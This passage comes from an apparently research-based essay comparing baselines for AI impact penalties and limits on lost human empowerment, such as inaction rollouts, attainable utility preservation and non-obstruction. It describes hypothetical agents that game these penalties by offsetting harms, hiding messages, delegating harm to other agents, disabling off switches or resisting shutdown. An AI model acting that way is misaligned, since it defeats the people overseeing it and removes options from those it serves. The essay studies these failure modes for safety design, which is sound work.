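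The last column shows one remedy, in which the designer penalizes any rise in the gap during a period, whatever the gap's level. The gap is the idle figure minus the actual one, and it can be negative. Stopping the flood takes the gap to −1 and jamming the rooms brings it back to 0, a rise of 1 bit. This rule penalizes the jam in all three cases, but it also penalizes help that ends. If an assistant pumps the rooms dry for a week, the gap rises by 1 bit when it stops, although the person is where they would have been without the help. The assistant would then have a reason not to help, or not to let anyone switch it off once it had started.

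The other remedy is to count the loss of each option separately, as relative reachability does. Say the flood threatens the eight ground-floor rooms. If the assistant stays idle, the person rents out the four back rooms upstairs and keeps the four at the front. If it stops the flood, they rent out the ground floor and keep all eight rooms upstairs. If it then jams the four front rooms, the loss is four rooms in sixteen, because the person would have had those rooms anyway and gaining the back rooms doesn't cancel their loss. If it jams the back rooms instead, the measured loss is zero, because the person wouldn't have kept them had the assistant stayed idle. Counting options separately therefore stops the assistant from trading one option for another, but the assistant can still take back whatever it gave.

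Such accounts also have to record who controls each option. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain reachable only because someone else brings it about. If the assistant keeps the key to the front rooms and opens them when it sees fit, the number of reachable rooms does not change, even though the person has lost control of the front rooms.

One of the 2018 experiments suggests another problem with ignoring gains. The agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the idle baseline, agents penalised only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. Presumably the first group disabled it because staying on increased their options, and gains were not penalised. These penalties measured the agent's own options. A limit on loss of the person's empowerment should work better, since the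 off switch is one of the person's options, but an earlier gain in the person's empowerment could offset the loss of the switch.

### Leaving bad offsetting to the task reward

In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest allowing all offsetting and relying on the task reward to prevent the bad kind. The designer rewards the agent for every step at which the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt, so putting it back forfeits the rest of the reward. The reward covers what the agent should do, including the effects it should preserve, and the penalty covers everything else. The one-off reward was poorly designed in any case. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in her first version of the environment, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again, collecting the reward each time.

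Where such a reward isn't practical, Vika would fall back on restarting the idle simulation after each reward. The simulation restarts from the rewarded state and keeps running, so later floods and lettings still cancel out of the comparison. She corrected a reader who thought the rewarded state itself became the baseline.

Restarting the baseline also removes the assistant's credit for work already rewarded. If the owner rewards the assistant at step 1 for stopping the flood, the person has 4 bits at step 1 and 3 bits from step 2 onwards in the new idle baseline. If the assistant wedges a door after the restart and the door jams at step 3, the person is left with 2 bits, which counts as a loss of 1. But Krakovna herself called the idea "a bit hacky", and it requires rewards that come rarely and only for finished work. An assistant that is rewarded a little at every step would restart its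 baseline at every step.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections to rewarding every state in which the task stays done.

- A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make harm worthwhile. Suppose the penalty is 1 unit per bit, and the owner pays 3 units for each step of the tenancy that the assistant arranged. The tenancy itself costs 1 unit per step. If the tenant threatens to leave without two of the person's four remaining rooms, the assistant does better to hand them over, at a total cost of 2, than to lose the 3.
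- Many tasks have no finished state. An assistant that runs the heating or maintains a piece of software earns its reward bit by bit.
- An agent that goes on earning after the task is done has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

The objection about shutdown doesn't apply to restarting the baseline, since the reward can still come all at once. The lack of a finished state is a problem for both versions.

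Filan raised a further difficulty on AXRP. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do many things they wouldn't have done had the AI stayed idle, and nobody could list those things in a reward function. Krakovna wasn't sure how to handle this, and thought it might require some information about human preferences. A small version of the problem arises in the house. Under the absolute difference, an assistant rewarded for dry rooms could dry all eight and then lock them. It would keep earning its reward because the rooms stay dry, and the person would have four rooms, just as in the idle course. With a limit that ignores gains, the assistant has no reason to lock them. So for lost empowerment, the repair matters mainly where the task closes options, as the letting did.

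Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide what the agent may undo. The agent must leave alone any effects of reaching the goal, but may undo anything else. In the shop example, having the shopping doesn't cause the draught in the hall, so the agent may close the door. However, someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

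### When idling is dangerous

In the examples so far, an idle assistant has done no harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that takes over a fast-moving car from a human driver. If the AI does nothing from that moment, the car crashes. With the crash as the baseline, almost anything the AI does to its passengers counts as an improvement.

This baseline gives the assistant credit in its most extreme form. Suppose the person used to run a pump by hand to keep the house dry, and the assistant took over the pump on the first day. If the assistant had been idle, the water would have risen until only one room was left, which gives the person 0 bits of empowerment. An assistant that runs the pump can therefore lock the other fifteen rooms without any measured loss.

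Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline should represent what happens by default, good or bad, because an agent isn't responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. That is reasonable for deciding who caused a crash, but less helpful to someone who wants a limit, because the person handed over the pump on the understanding that the assistant would run it. In such cases the baseline needs a competent substitute for the assistant, and Lindner and colleagues warn that designing one can take a lot of expert work.

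### Small actions and plain luck

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They think this shouldn't count as a high impact, since many small things could have swung the vote. But if Bob would have won had the AI been idle from the start, measuring against that baseline means counting the whole difference between the two outcomes as an effect of the breakfast.

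In an environment this sensitive, nearly every action moves the world far from where it would have been had the agent stayed idle. Lindner and colleagues expect that the penalty will either stop the agent from doing anything or, if the designer lowers it until the agent acts, be too weak to prevent real harm. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction.

Empowerment is less affected by chance than a measure of all change, because the person has the same number of rooms whoever wins the election. But chance can still change the number of rooms. Suppose that after the flood there is an even chance that a tenant writes, whatever the assistant does, and that the simulation of the idle assistant generates its chance events independently. In a quarter of cases the tenant writes in the real world but not in the simulation. The measured loss is then 1 bit, so the assistant is assigned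 an average loss of 0.25 bits that it did not cause.

One answer is to compare probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, and average over everything the assistant doesn't control. This works if the designer compares whole policies in advance, because the person can expect 2.5 bits either way and the loss is zero. It fails if the designer compares the actual state with the average. Once the tenant has written, the person can expect only 2 bits, half a bit below the average, and the assistant can make up the difference by losing the email.

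Krakovna and colleagues have a similar example, in which a person has a one in ten chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should let the person knock it over in that one case and leave the vase alone in the other nine. They conclude that chance events must turn out the same way in the real course of events and the idle one. A simulator can do this by using the same random seed for both, but they don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

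Robotics researchers have a partial method. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a system that observes the result of a robot's action, infers the friction, masses and disturbances behind it, and predicts what another action would have done under the same conditions. But the paper also shows that two models can agree on the effects of every action, and so fit all possible data equally well, while disagreeing about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, the tenant may write on the same days whether the assistant is active or idle, or the assistant being active may change which days those are, so that the tenant writes on exactly the days when they otherwise wouldn't have. In both cases, the tenant has an even chance of writing whether the assistant is active or idle. But in the first case the person never loses any empowerment because of the assistant, and in the second they lose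 1 bit half the time. No amount of data would show which is true, so the designer has to assume one or the other.

Naiff and Goel would count only effects that the agent can predict. This seems the best available rule. If an assistant serves apricots for breakfast and couldn't have predicted that this would get Alice elected, the election result doesn't count against it. Krakovna worried on AXRP that an agent might use such chains of events on purpose. The rule covers that case too, at least in principle, because an assistant that serves apricots in order to get Alice elected has predicted the effect.

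### Long deployments

The idle simulation has to run for as long as the assistant does, and its errors build up. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) gives a bound. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the most by which a small difference between two states can grow in one step. After K steps the error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

Over fifty steps, the bound on accumulated error is 50ε when L = 1 and about 1,160ε when L = 1.1. A model can avoid this build-up by predicting the end state directly, but that prediction may get harder to learn as K grows.

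*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the known remedies and finds that none of them eliminates the problem. One is to correct the simulation periodically against what actually happens. This works only for the parts of the world that the assistant couldn't have affected, because nobody can observe how the rest would have gone if the assistant had stayed idle. If a flood comes, for example, the designer can put the real flood into the simulated house instead of predicting one.

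Even a perfect simulation might become irrelevant because, as Krakovna told AXRP, a world in which the agent has done nothing for years looks less and less like the one people live in. She also found it odd that the comparison depends on how much time has passed. Nobody can work out the loss from the house at step 3 without knowing when the assistant started. An assistant that only speeds things up also shows a temporary loss. If it helps the person let the rooms at step 1 instead of step 2, they have 2 bits at step 1, against 3 in the idle course. This 1-bit loss disappears at step 2, when the person lets the rooms in the idle course too.

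To remove the clock, Vika suggests that the designer either draw one state at random from the idle simulation and use it throughout, or calculate a single penalty at the start by simulating the agent's whole policy next to the idle one. The first option would bring back some of the trouble with a fixed baseline, because the letting would count as a loss again if the state came from before it.

Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the plan with idling for the same number of steps from now. The simulation stays short and the agent has no reason to undo what it did years ago, but it can still close the front door behind it. Effects that arrive after those steps don't count. In the house example, a three-step comparison from the start counts the jam. With two-step comparisons, the first ends before the door jams, and the second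 starts with the wedge already in place, so the door would jam even if the agent idled.

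## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the designer compares the world after each of the assistant's actions with the world as it would be had the assistant skipped only that action. The effects of earlier actions are on both sides of the comparison, so the assistant gains nothing by reversing them. In gridworld tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this baseline left the sushi on the belt and kept the vase safe after saving it, under every measure of change the researchers tried.

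The designer can also calculate this baseline from the previous state alone, without tracking how much time has passed or how the house reached that state. Vika lists this among its advantages. Each comparison starts from the house's actual state, so a flood that has already happened is included in both outcomes being compared, and no one has to predict it.

### How the calculation runs

For an action that the assistant takes at step t, the calculation has four stages:

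1. Start from the state just before the action.
2. Predict two next states: sₜ, where the assistant acts, and s′ₜ, where it idles.
3. Continue from both states with the assistant idle, while the person, the tenant and the weather do whatever the forecast has them do. These continuations are the inaction rollouts.
4. Measure the person's empowerment along both rollouts, and charge the assistant for the difference.

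Krakovna and colleagues combine all the steps of a rollout into one discounted average. With empowerment E as the thing measured, their formula becomes

RV(s) = (1 − γ) × [E(s) + γE(s⁽¹⁾) + γ²E(s⁽²⁾) + …]

charge at step t = f(RV(s′ₜ) − RV(sₜ))

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k idle steps from s, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The function f determines whether gains count.

If the assistant in the house wedges the door at step 1 and then idles, the person has 3 bits at step 1, 2 at step 2 and 1 from step 3 onwards. If it idles from step 1 instead, the person has 3 bits at step 1 and 2 from step 2 onwards. The two rollouts differ by 1 bit from step 3 onwards, so the penalty is γ² bits, or 0.98 when γ is 0.99. Turner and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the rollouts at a single later step. If that step is step 3, the penalty is exactly 1 bit. The examples below use this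 version unless they mention a discount.

The assistant receives this penalty once, at step 1. At steps 2 and 3 it does nothing, which is also the baseline, so the penalty is zero even as the door jams. The initial inaction baseline penalizes the jam at every step, so a designer who switches between the two baselines has to reset the penalty per bit.

### Rollout length and the measure's horizon

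Rollouts and empowerment measures with a horizon longer than one step both look ahead, but they make different assumptions about the person, so a longer horizon doesn't make rollouts unnecessary. A rollout follows the person's forecast behavior, while the measure counts all the places the person could end up by taking any sequence of actions open to them within its horizon.

Suppose the designer skips the rollout and applies a three-step measure right after the assistant wedges the door. The measure still counts the rooms behind the door, because the person could walk through before it jams and be in one of them when the three steps end. It also counts the option of pulling out the wedge, even if the person doesn't know the wedge is there. After a two-step rollout, the door has already jammed when measurement starts, so the loss shows up even in a measure that covers only the present step.

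The rollout therefore has to last long enough for the slowest effect the designer cares about to appear, and the horizon has to be long enough for the person to use their options. If the rollout stops at step 2, the wedge incurs no penalty. A comparison at a single later step can also miss effects that appear and disappear before that step. The discounted average captures both delayed and temporary effects, but its recursive form assumes a deterministic world. Krakovna and colleagues could not use that form in their off-switch environment, which is not deterministic.

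### What the assistant gains by removing the wedge

Suppose the assistant pulls the wedge out at step 2. The person then has 2 bits of empowerment at step 3, compared with 1 bit if the assistant had done nothing at step 2. The total penalty for the episode now depends on how the designer treats gains in empowerment.

| What the assistant does | Losses only | Any change | Gains and losses summed |
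|---|---|---|---|
| Wedges the door and leaves it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Wedges the door, then removes the wedge | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wedges the door, then hides the tenant's email | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only hides the tenant's email | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stops the flood, then jams half the rooms | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If only losses count, the assistant has already been penalized for wedging the door and gets no credit for removing the wedge, so it will leave the wedge in if taking it out requires any effort. If any change counts, removing the wedge is penalized as much as inserting it was, which gives the assistant a reason to leave the door jammed. Removing the wedge is worthwhile only if gains and losses are summed.

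The third and fourth rows show a drawback of the sum. An assistant that hides the tenant's email gets the same credit as one that removes the wedge, because both actions leave the person with more open rooms than idling would. When nothing is random and every comparison looks at the same final step, the summed charges equal the person's empowerment had the assistant idled from the start, minus their actual empowerment. This is because the idle branch at each step continues the acting branch from the step before, so the middle terms cancel. Summing gains and losses therefore brings back the initial inaction baseline without its cutoff at zero, including its incentives to offset.

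Counting only losses from that baseline does prevent earlier help from offsetting later harm. An assistant that stops the flood and then jams half the rooms is charged 1 bit for the jam, because its earlier help is on both sides of the comparison. The assistant can also stop helping without a charge if the help depended on its continued action. If it pumps the rooms dry every day and one day stops, stopping is the idle action, so the charge is zero. If the pump runs by itself until someone switches it off, the assistant is charged for switching it off.

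### The red light

The wedge shows that an assistant may have no reason to undo a delayed effect it has set up. In Vika's main example of this problem, an agent drives along a straight road and earns its reward at the far end. It has to accelerate to get the car moving, and the car then coasts at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Further along there is a red light, with a pedestrian on the crossing.

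When the agent accelerates, the car in the inaction rollout coasts through the light and hits the pedestrian. The agent receives the full penalty for this at once, whether or not it later brakes. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for coasting. Braking brings no reward, and Vika thinks it would probably incur a penalty. The initial inaction baseline gives the right incentive here, since a car whose driver never acted would still be parked at the start.

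The result is the same when the penalty is based on the pedestrian's empowerment, unless gains and losses are summed. Suppose the pedestrian has 4 bits of empowerment, and accelerating adds a penalty of 4. If the agent then brakes, the total penalty stays at 4 when only losses count, rises to 8 when any change counts, and falls to 0 when gains and losses are summed. So only the sum gives the agent a reason to brake. Under the other two rules, increasing the penalty per bit doesn't help. A high enough penalty keeps the car parked, and any penalty low enough to let it set off leaves the agent with no reason to brake, unless the task reward supplies one.

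Lindner and colleagues would like to try assuming that the agent carries on with its own plan after each action. If the plan includes braking, the agent can then accelerate without a penalty. But when it reaches the light, coasting is still the idle action and still incurs no penalty, so an agent that revises its plan there can drive on without ever incurring one.

The example also led to a disagreement in the discussion below Vika's post. Stuart Armstrong argued that an impact measure must take some account of meaning to distinguish a pedestrian's death from a pigeon's taking flight. Vika replied that the baseline should encourage an agent to undo any delayed effect, and that the measure of change can distinguish the two cases because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options. A measure of people's empowerment separates them even more sharply, since the pigeon's flight doesn't change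 anyone's options. But someone has to decide whose empowerment counts, because a limit that protects only the car's owner would not cover the pedestrian.

### When stopping halfway is dangerous

An assistant in the middle of a job often can't safely do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The baseline is therefore a crash at every bend, as it was when the comparison was with a driver who had been idle since the start.

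Rollouts make this worse by heavily penalizing the assistant for starting a car trip and barely penalizing it for taking control away from the passenger along the way. Suppose a passenger can ask for any of four destinations, which gives them 2 bits. If the assistant sets off and then idles, the car leaves the road two steps later and the passenger has 0 bits from then on. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for setting off is 2γ², or about 1.96 bits, even though the assistant intends to steer. Now suppose the car is already moving and the assistant refuses to go to two of the four destinations. The passenger loses 1 bit, but the rollouts predict a crash two steps later whether or not the assistant refuses, so the loss counts only for those two steps. The penalty is 1 − γ², or about 0.02 bits.

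A reply to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes a related fault, in which the agent incurs a penalty each time it steers to stay on the road. A limit on lost empowerment mostly avoids this fault, because steering prevents a loss of empowerment.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but add that it is hard to define one that works for every task. Until someone does, the stepwise baseline suits assistants that can stop at any moment without harm, such as a program that drafts letters. A program moving a person's savings between banks probably can't stop halfway without harm.

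### Looking forward from the present

Naiff and Goel describe a version that they call the future inaction baseline, in which the default is a world where the agent stops acting from now on. Let T be the rule by which the world moves from one state to the next. Before the agent acts in state sₜ, it compares two predictions for τ steps ahead:

- with the action: T(sₜ, a), followed by τ − 1 idle steps
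- without it: τ idle steps from sₜ

These are the same two branches as before, and in a predictable world the answer is the same.

Naiff and Goel point out that comparing actions before one is taken requires only a prediction of what each would cause. A designer who makes the comparison afterwards has to say what would have happened otherwise on that particular occasion. Comparing beforehand also helps with chance events, because a tenant who may or may not write is equally likely to write whether the system acts or does nothing.

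Naiff and Goel acknowledge that looking forward doesn't help with cars on a curve or with effects that arrive after the window ends. Their agent also uses its own model of the world for both predictions. An assistant that doesn't know doors can jam will predict no loss from the wedge, and once the door has jammed, the mistake can't be corrected at a later step under this baseline. The initial inaction baseline works better here because the loss shows up when it happens, even if nobody foresaw it.

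### Attainable utility preservation

The method most closely associated with this baseline is attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced. It starts from a set of auxiliary goals that need have nothing to do with the agent's task. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best score the agent could still achieve if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ be the idle action. In the form that Naiff and Goel give, the penalty is

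Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The method penalizes an action that makes the auxiliary goals much easier or much harder to achieve. It penalizes making them easier because it is meant to keep the agent from amassing power. Turner commented on Vika's post that he mainly thinks of impact measures as a way to stop catastrophic power-seeking, and that he considers avoiding side effects hopeless without doing so.

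Replacing the agent's scores with the person's changes the purpose of the penalty. Suppose each goal is to be in one of the sixteen rooms, and the person scores 1 for every room they can reach. At step 3 they can reach four rooms if the assistant idles at step 1 and two if it wedges the door, so the penalty is 2 ÷ 4, or one half. This behaves much like a measure in bits, where halving the number of reachable rooms is always a loss of 1 bit. But the reason for penalizing gains no longer applies, since nobody is trying to stop the person from reaching more rooms.

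Measuring human empowerment instead of the agent's own abilities can also capture damage far from the agent. Turner notes that if an agent breaks a vase on the other side of the planet, the damage will never show up in a measure of what the agent itself can achieve. It would show up in the empowerment of a person who lives next to the vase.

### An agent that restricts its own options

Armstrong found that a penalty of this kind can make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. In his gridworld, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which is worth γⁿ when the robot is n steps away. The robot's starting position and the blue button are each 7 steps from the red button.

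- The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps. It brings the robot within 3 steps of the red button and out again, for a total penalty of 2(γ³ − γ⁷).
- A detour of 46 steps takes the robot up to 30 steps away from the red button and back, for a total of 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).
- If the robot can first block itself from moving south, it incurs a single penalty for making the red button harder to reach. With a block of 14 turns, the penalty is γ⁷ − γ¹⁵. While the block lasts, the robot can take the direct route without any further penalty, because the block alone decides how soon it could reach the red button.

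With a discount factor of 0.8, chosen here for illustration, the three totals are about 0.60, 0.42 and 0.17. The robot prefers to block itself from pressing the red button, even though it would never have pressed it. The same problem arises in similar examples with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, so the stepwise comparison isn't the cause.

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributes the effect to the penalty's dependence on which actions are available to the agent, since the penalty includes the best the agent could do. A penalty that depends only on the states of the world is an ordinary reward, and an agent that maximises an ordinary reward has no incentive to restrict its later actions. Armstrong qualifies this result, because a restriction on moving south can also be described as a state in which moving south has no effect.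 Under that description, the agent is formally consistent but behaves just as before.

One reply to the gridworld example was that the inconsistency appears only because the model leaves out the agent's act of restricting itself. Another was that the behaviour has some benefit, since the designer may want an agent that limits its own power. In a comment on the second post, sudhanshu_kasewa asked whether such a free action can exist if it isn't in the model's list of actions.

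The original argument mostly fails for a person's empowerment, because that measure depends on what the person can do. An assistant that blocks itself from moving south doesn't change which rooms the person can reach. The argument does apply when the person acts through the assistant, as with a lift that only the assistant can run, because restricting the assistant then also restricts the person.

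But this baseline also creates a problem for protecting people, because it can penalize one lasting loss less than repeated temporary ones. Suppose the assistant has to block a door that leads to half the open rooms when it cleans the house each morning, and clears the door every evening. If only losses count, each morning adds a penalty of 1 bit, because the rollout assumes that the assistant leaves the door blocked. Ten days add up to 10 bits. An assistant that blocks the door on the first morning and never clears it receives a penalty of 1 bit in total. If any change counts, the totals are 20 bits and 1 bit. Leaving the door blocked is also consistent over time, since the assistant would choose the same plan every morning. The initial inaction baseline has the opposite effect, because it adds a penalty at every step until the assistant clears the door.

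### Handing the work to someone else

An assistant can also avoid penalties by getting another agent to act. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* considers an agent that builds a second agent and then does nothing. Without rollouts, the first agent's actual action at every later step is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second agent does. This defeats every measure of impact, including those that compare many facts about the world.

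According to the replies, a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, with or without a second agent. With rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty when it builds the second agent, for whatever that agent goes on to do. The original argument then shifts to the size of this penalty, which applies only once. Because the second agent can also act with great precision, building it may be the useful action with the smallest penalty for the first agent.

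Naiff and Goel explain that a penalty on the agent's own gains in ability can miss what a second agent gains, and that persuading a human to do the work raises the same issue. A limit on a person's losses is safer, because the person loses access to locked rooms no matter who locks them. Suppose the assistant hires a contractor who will lock half the person's open rooms. With a long enough rollout, hiring the contractor counts as a loss of 1 bit, the same as if the assistant had locked the rooms itself.

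The weakness of this method is that it relies on the assistant's forecast. If the assistant expects only a 10 per cent chance that the contractor will lock the rooms, it counts an expected loss of 0.1 bits. If the contractor does lock them, the assistant is idle by then, so comparing its action with doing nothing shows no difference, and it never counts the other 0.9 bits.

### Imagining a one-minute freeze

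A person may want an assistant to change what would otherwise happen, for example by protecting them from someone else. A 2024 attempt to define corrigibility (an AI's openness to correction by the people it serves) penalized an AI for any difference between people's actual values and the values they would have if the AI always did nothing. In an online exchange, a critic pointed out that such an AI couldn't defend people against manipulation by others, apparently even if they asked it to. The manipulation would succeed if the AI always did nothing, so the AI would have to keep people's values close to the manipulated ones.

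The definition's author, who has since called the formalism critically flawed, accepted the point and suggested making the comparison over a much shorter period. Every minute, the AI would toss a quantum coin with one chance in 10³⁰ of making it freeze for that minute. Otherwise it would act normally. The baseline is what people would value if the AI froze now. The AI could then build someone a fortress on request. Over the years, that person's values might come to differ greatly from what they would have been with a permanently idle AI, but the difference in each minute would be small.

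The original objection is weaker against a limit on lost empowerment. Suppose a neighbour is about to wall off half of someone's rooms, and the assistant prevents it. The person has 1 bit more empowerment than if the assistant had been permanently idle, and a limit that counts only losses allows this. Defending the person is a problem only if any change counts, as it did in the definition of corrigibility.

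The short freeze, however, makes delayed effects harder to detect, because the assistant resumes its plans after the minute ends. If it froze at step 1 in the house, it would wedge the door at step 2, and the door would jam one step later. The comparison then shows a loss of 1 bit for a single step, or no loss if the measurement ends with the frozen minute. An inaction rollout keeps the assistant idle, so the whole jam counts as an effect of the wedge. Many small losses could also add up even if no single minute shows a large loss.

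### How recent designs use the baseline

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, an agent uses scores on randomly generated goals to compare each action with doing nothing. It learns these scores from its own experience. The agent counts only losses when measuring side effects, but adds gains and losses together when measuring the effect on another person, using the same scores to estimate how well off someone in that person's position would be.

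The test environments contain vats that the agent can smash, and some environments have a person trapped in a vat. In the simplest of these, an agent with only the side-effects term left nearly all vats whole and rescued the person in 0.3 per cent of episodes. An agent with both terms rescued them in 99.8 per cent. A cap on losses would not have produced these rescues, because the trapped person loses nothing more if the agent walks past. The agent rescued the person because it was credited for gains, and the same kind of credit would reward an assistant for hiding the tenant's email. The tests could not reveal this problem, because the other person never moves and makes no choices that the agent could block.

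*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. Low impact ranks fourth among the agent's five separate objectives, above only the task itself. The low-impact term averages the absolute change that the agent expects in a set of auxiliary scores. Its reference is a purely symbolic idle action, defined to leave the world exactly as it is. The term therefore compares each action's outcome with the current state, which differs from the outcome of actually doing nothing whenever the world changes by itself. If the sixteen rooms supplied the scores and the agent expected the flood in the next step, the term would register a change of one half whatever the agent did. This doesn't matter in Nayebi's one-round game, because only the agent and the human act.

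For longer interactions, Nayebi adds a condition that is closer to a limit on lost empowerment. A meter between 0 and 1 records how much control people have lost, and no action may raise its expected next value above what it would be after doing nothing. This is a stepwise inaction baseline with a cap of zero on added loss and no rollouts. The designer decides in advance how much each kind of action moves the meter, so wedging the door would break the rule only if the designer already knew that wedged doors jam.

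Nayebi also bounds the total loss of control. If the agent doesn't lie, take irreversible actions or act without approval, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ within T steps is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Since the meter can't go above 1, this bound is never lower than about 0.61. Over a hundred steps it is at least 0.995, so it provides almost no assurance.

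## Comparing with a world without the assistant, or with another policy

An idle assistant is still there, and people plan around it, as the owner of the sixteen-room house did by not hiring a caretaker. At step 3 the person has 1 bit of empowerment, compared with 2 if the assistant had been idle and 3 if there had been none. The loss under the no-deployment baseline therefore has two parts:

3 − 1 = (3 − 2) + (2 − 1)

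The wedged door accounts for the last bit. The person lost the other bit because the assistant's presence displaced help, and would have lost it even if the assistant had never acted.

### When the assistant's presence matters

Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world without the AI as their baseline, but their proposal makes the caretaker easy to remove from it. They turn the AI on with a signal sent along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal so that the AI never turns on. The baseline is the range of futures to expect if that happens. The chance must be above zero because otherwise the probabilities of those futures, conditional on the AI never turning on, are undefined.

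In the world where the signal fails, people have still built the AI and tried to switch it on. Armstrong and Levinstein note that these people would probably try again, and suggest ways to make the AI ignore this. They also put the AI in a sealed box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. Any effect it has must then come from its decisions, not its existence. But the owner of the house believes they have a working assistant in both worlds, so they don't hire the caretaker. The flood comes, and they end up with 2 bits, as they would with an idle assistant. To count the caretaker, a designer has to go back further, to the decision to get an assistant.

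Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, formally distinguish the two cases. Their model has a table of transition probabilities for each action the agent can take, and another table, P_∅, for a world where nobody deploys the agent. (Turner and colleagues instead use ∅ for the idle action.) The baseline is the value people can expect under P_∅, starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available. An agent is detrimental if it does worse than this baseline.

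To judge how bad a shortfall is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the orthogonal value. This is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as one where every state is drawn at random. If a robot knocks over a vase, the resulting value is below the baseline but still far above the orthogonal value.

The same scale could work for empowerment. Suppose the person would have 0.5 bits on average in a house whose doors were locked or unlocked at random. The actual 1 bit is then four fifths of the way down from the no-deployment baseline of 3 bits to that random level, since (3 − 1) ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.8. From the idle baseline of 2 bits, it is two thirds of the way down.

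The designer still has to decide what goes into P_∅. Marklund and colleagues treat P_∅ as uncertain and average over the possibilities. If there was only an even chance that the owner would have hired a caretaker, the baseline is 2.5 bits and the loss is 1.5 bits.

Counting displaced help changes what a limit requires. If the limit is half a bit, the assistant breaches it at step 1 by doing nothing, because the caretaker would have stopped the flood. To comply, the assistant has to stop the flood itself or get the owner to hire someone in time. That seems fair for an assistant that took over a caretaker's job, but not for one the owner bought to write letters. The same rule covers the person who used to run the pump by hand. If they had never had an assistant, they would have kept pumping, so if the assistant runs the pump but locks fifteen rooms, the locked rooms now count as a loss.

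An assistant's presence can also help people. Suppose a squatter would take four rooms of a house if it had no assistant, but stays away because it has one. The assistant can then lock four rooms without causing any loss relative to the no-deployment baseline. Measured against the inaction baseline, the loss is four rooms, because an idle assistant would also have kept the squatter away.

### Non-obstruction

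Turner proposed a version of the no-deployment comparison that looks at each goal separately. He called it non-obstruction. For every goal the person might have, it asks whether they are worse off with the AI on than with it off:

V(g, on) ≥ V(g, off) for every goal g in a set S

Here V(g, on) is how well the person achieves goal g if they pursue it as best they can while the AI is running. V(g, off) is the corresponding value if nobody activates the AI.

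This handles renting out rooms better than counting open rooms does. Someone who wants to use a particular room wouldn't rent it out, so renting out rooms never counts against the assistant. Someone who wants rental income would rent out half the house, and an assistant that hid the tenant's email would obstruct them. The flooded rooms and the rooms behind the jammed door still count against the assistant, because a person who wanted those rooms could have used them with a caretaker instead of the assistant.

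The test is very strict, because an assistant that opens fifty new rooms and locks one cupboard still obstructs anyone who wants the cupboard. S has to exclude some goals, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, which every AI obstructs. If an assistant passes and the goals in S are the ones being measured, the person's power under Heitzig and Potham's formula can't have fallen, because the formula's value never falls when every goal is at least as attainable as before. An assistant can also fail the test without lowering that value, since gains on some goals can offset losses on others.

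A published critique argued that the world without the AI is a poor baseline because people make mistakes in it. Suppose a person might have any of three goals for their house, and without an assistant they would rush into a conversion that suits only the first. They would attain a value of 10 if the first turns out to be their goal, and 2 if either of the others does. An assistant could suggest a slower plan worth 9.9 for the first goal and 8 for each of the others. Most people would want to hear about this plan, but non-obstruction rules it out because 9.9 is less than 10. The critic thought that an AI following non-obstruction might even take irreversible steps to keep people to their hasty plans.

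The critic first suggested comparing people's empowerment with that of people who don't have the AI but know everything it knows, but later dropped the idea because it assumes people act better than they do. An AI could then arrange things so that a person loses everything after a single mistake, as long as someone who made no mistakes would lose nothing.

Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why human control is valuable, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He also suggested a margin, such as requiring that people can attain at least 98 per cent of what they could with the AI off. In the example, this lowers the floor for the first goal to 9.8, so the slower plan passes. The critic agreed that a margin would deal with the likely cases.

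This margin allows little loss of empowerment. With ζ = 2, making every goal 2 per cent less attainable lowers empowerment by 2 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.06 bits. A cap on total empowerment would have allowed the slower plan without a margin, because large gains on two goals outweigh a small loss on the third.

Another objection was that if people left one AI off, they might activate a worse one, and almost anything would look harmless by comparison. Turner thought this was a silly baseline. He would compare with the ordinary state of affairs, such as the early twenty-first century, which makes the no-deployment baseline a kind of starting state again.

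### Non-obstruction and shutdown

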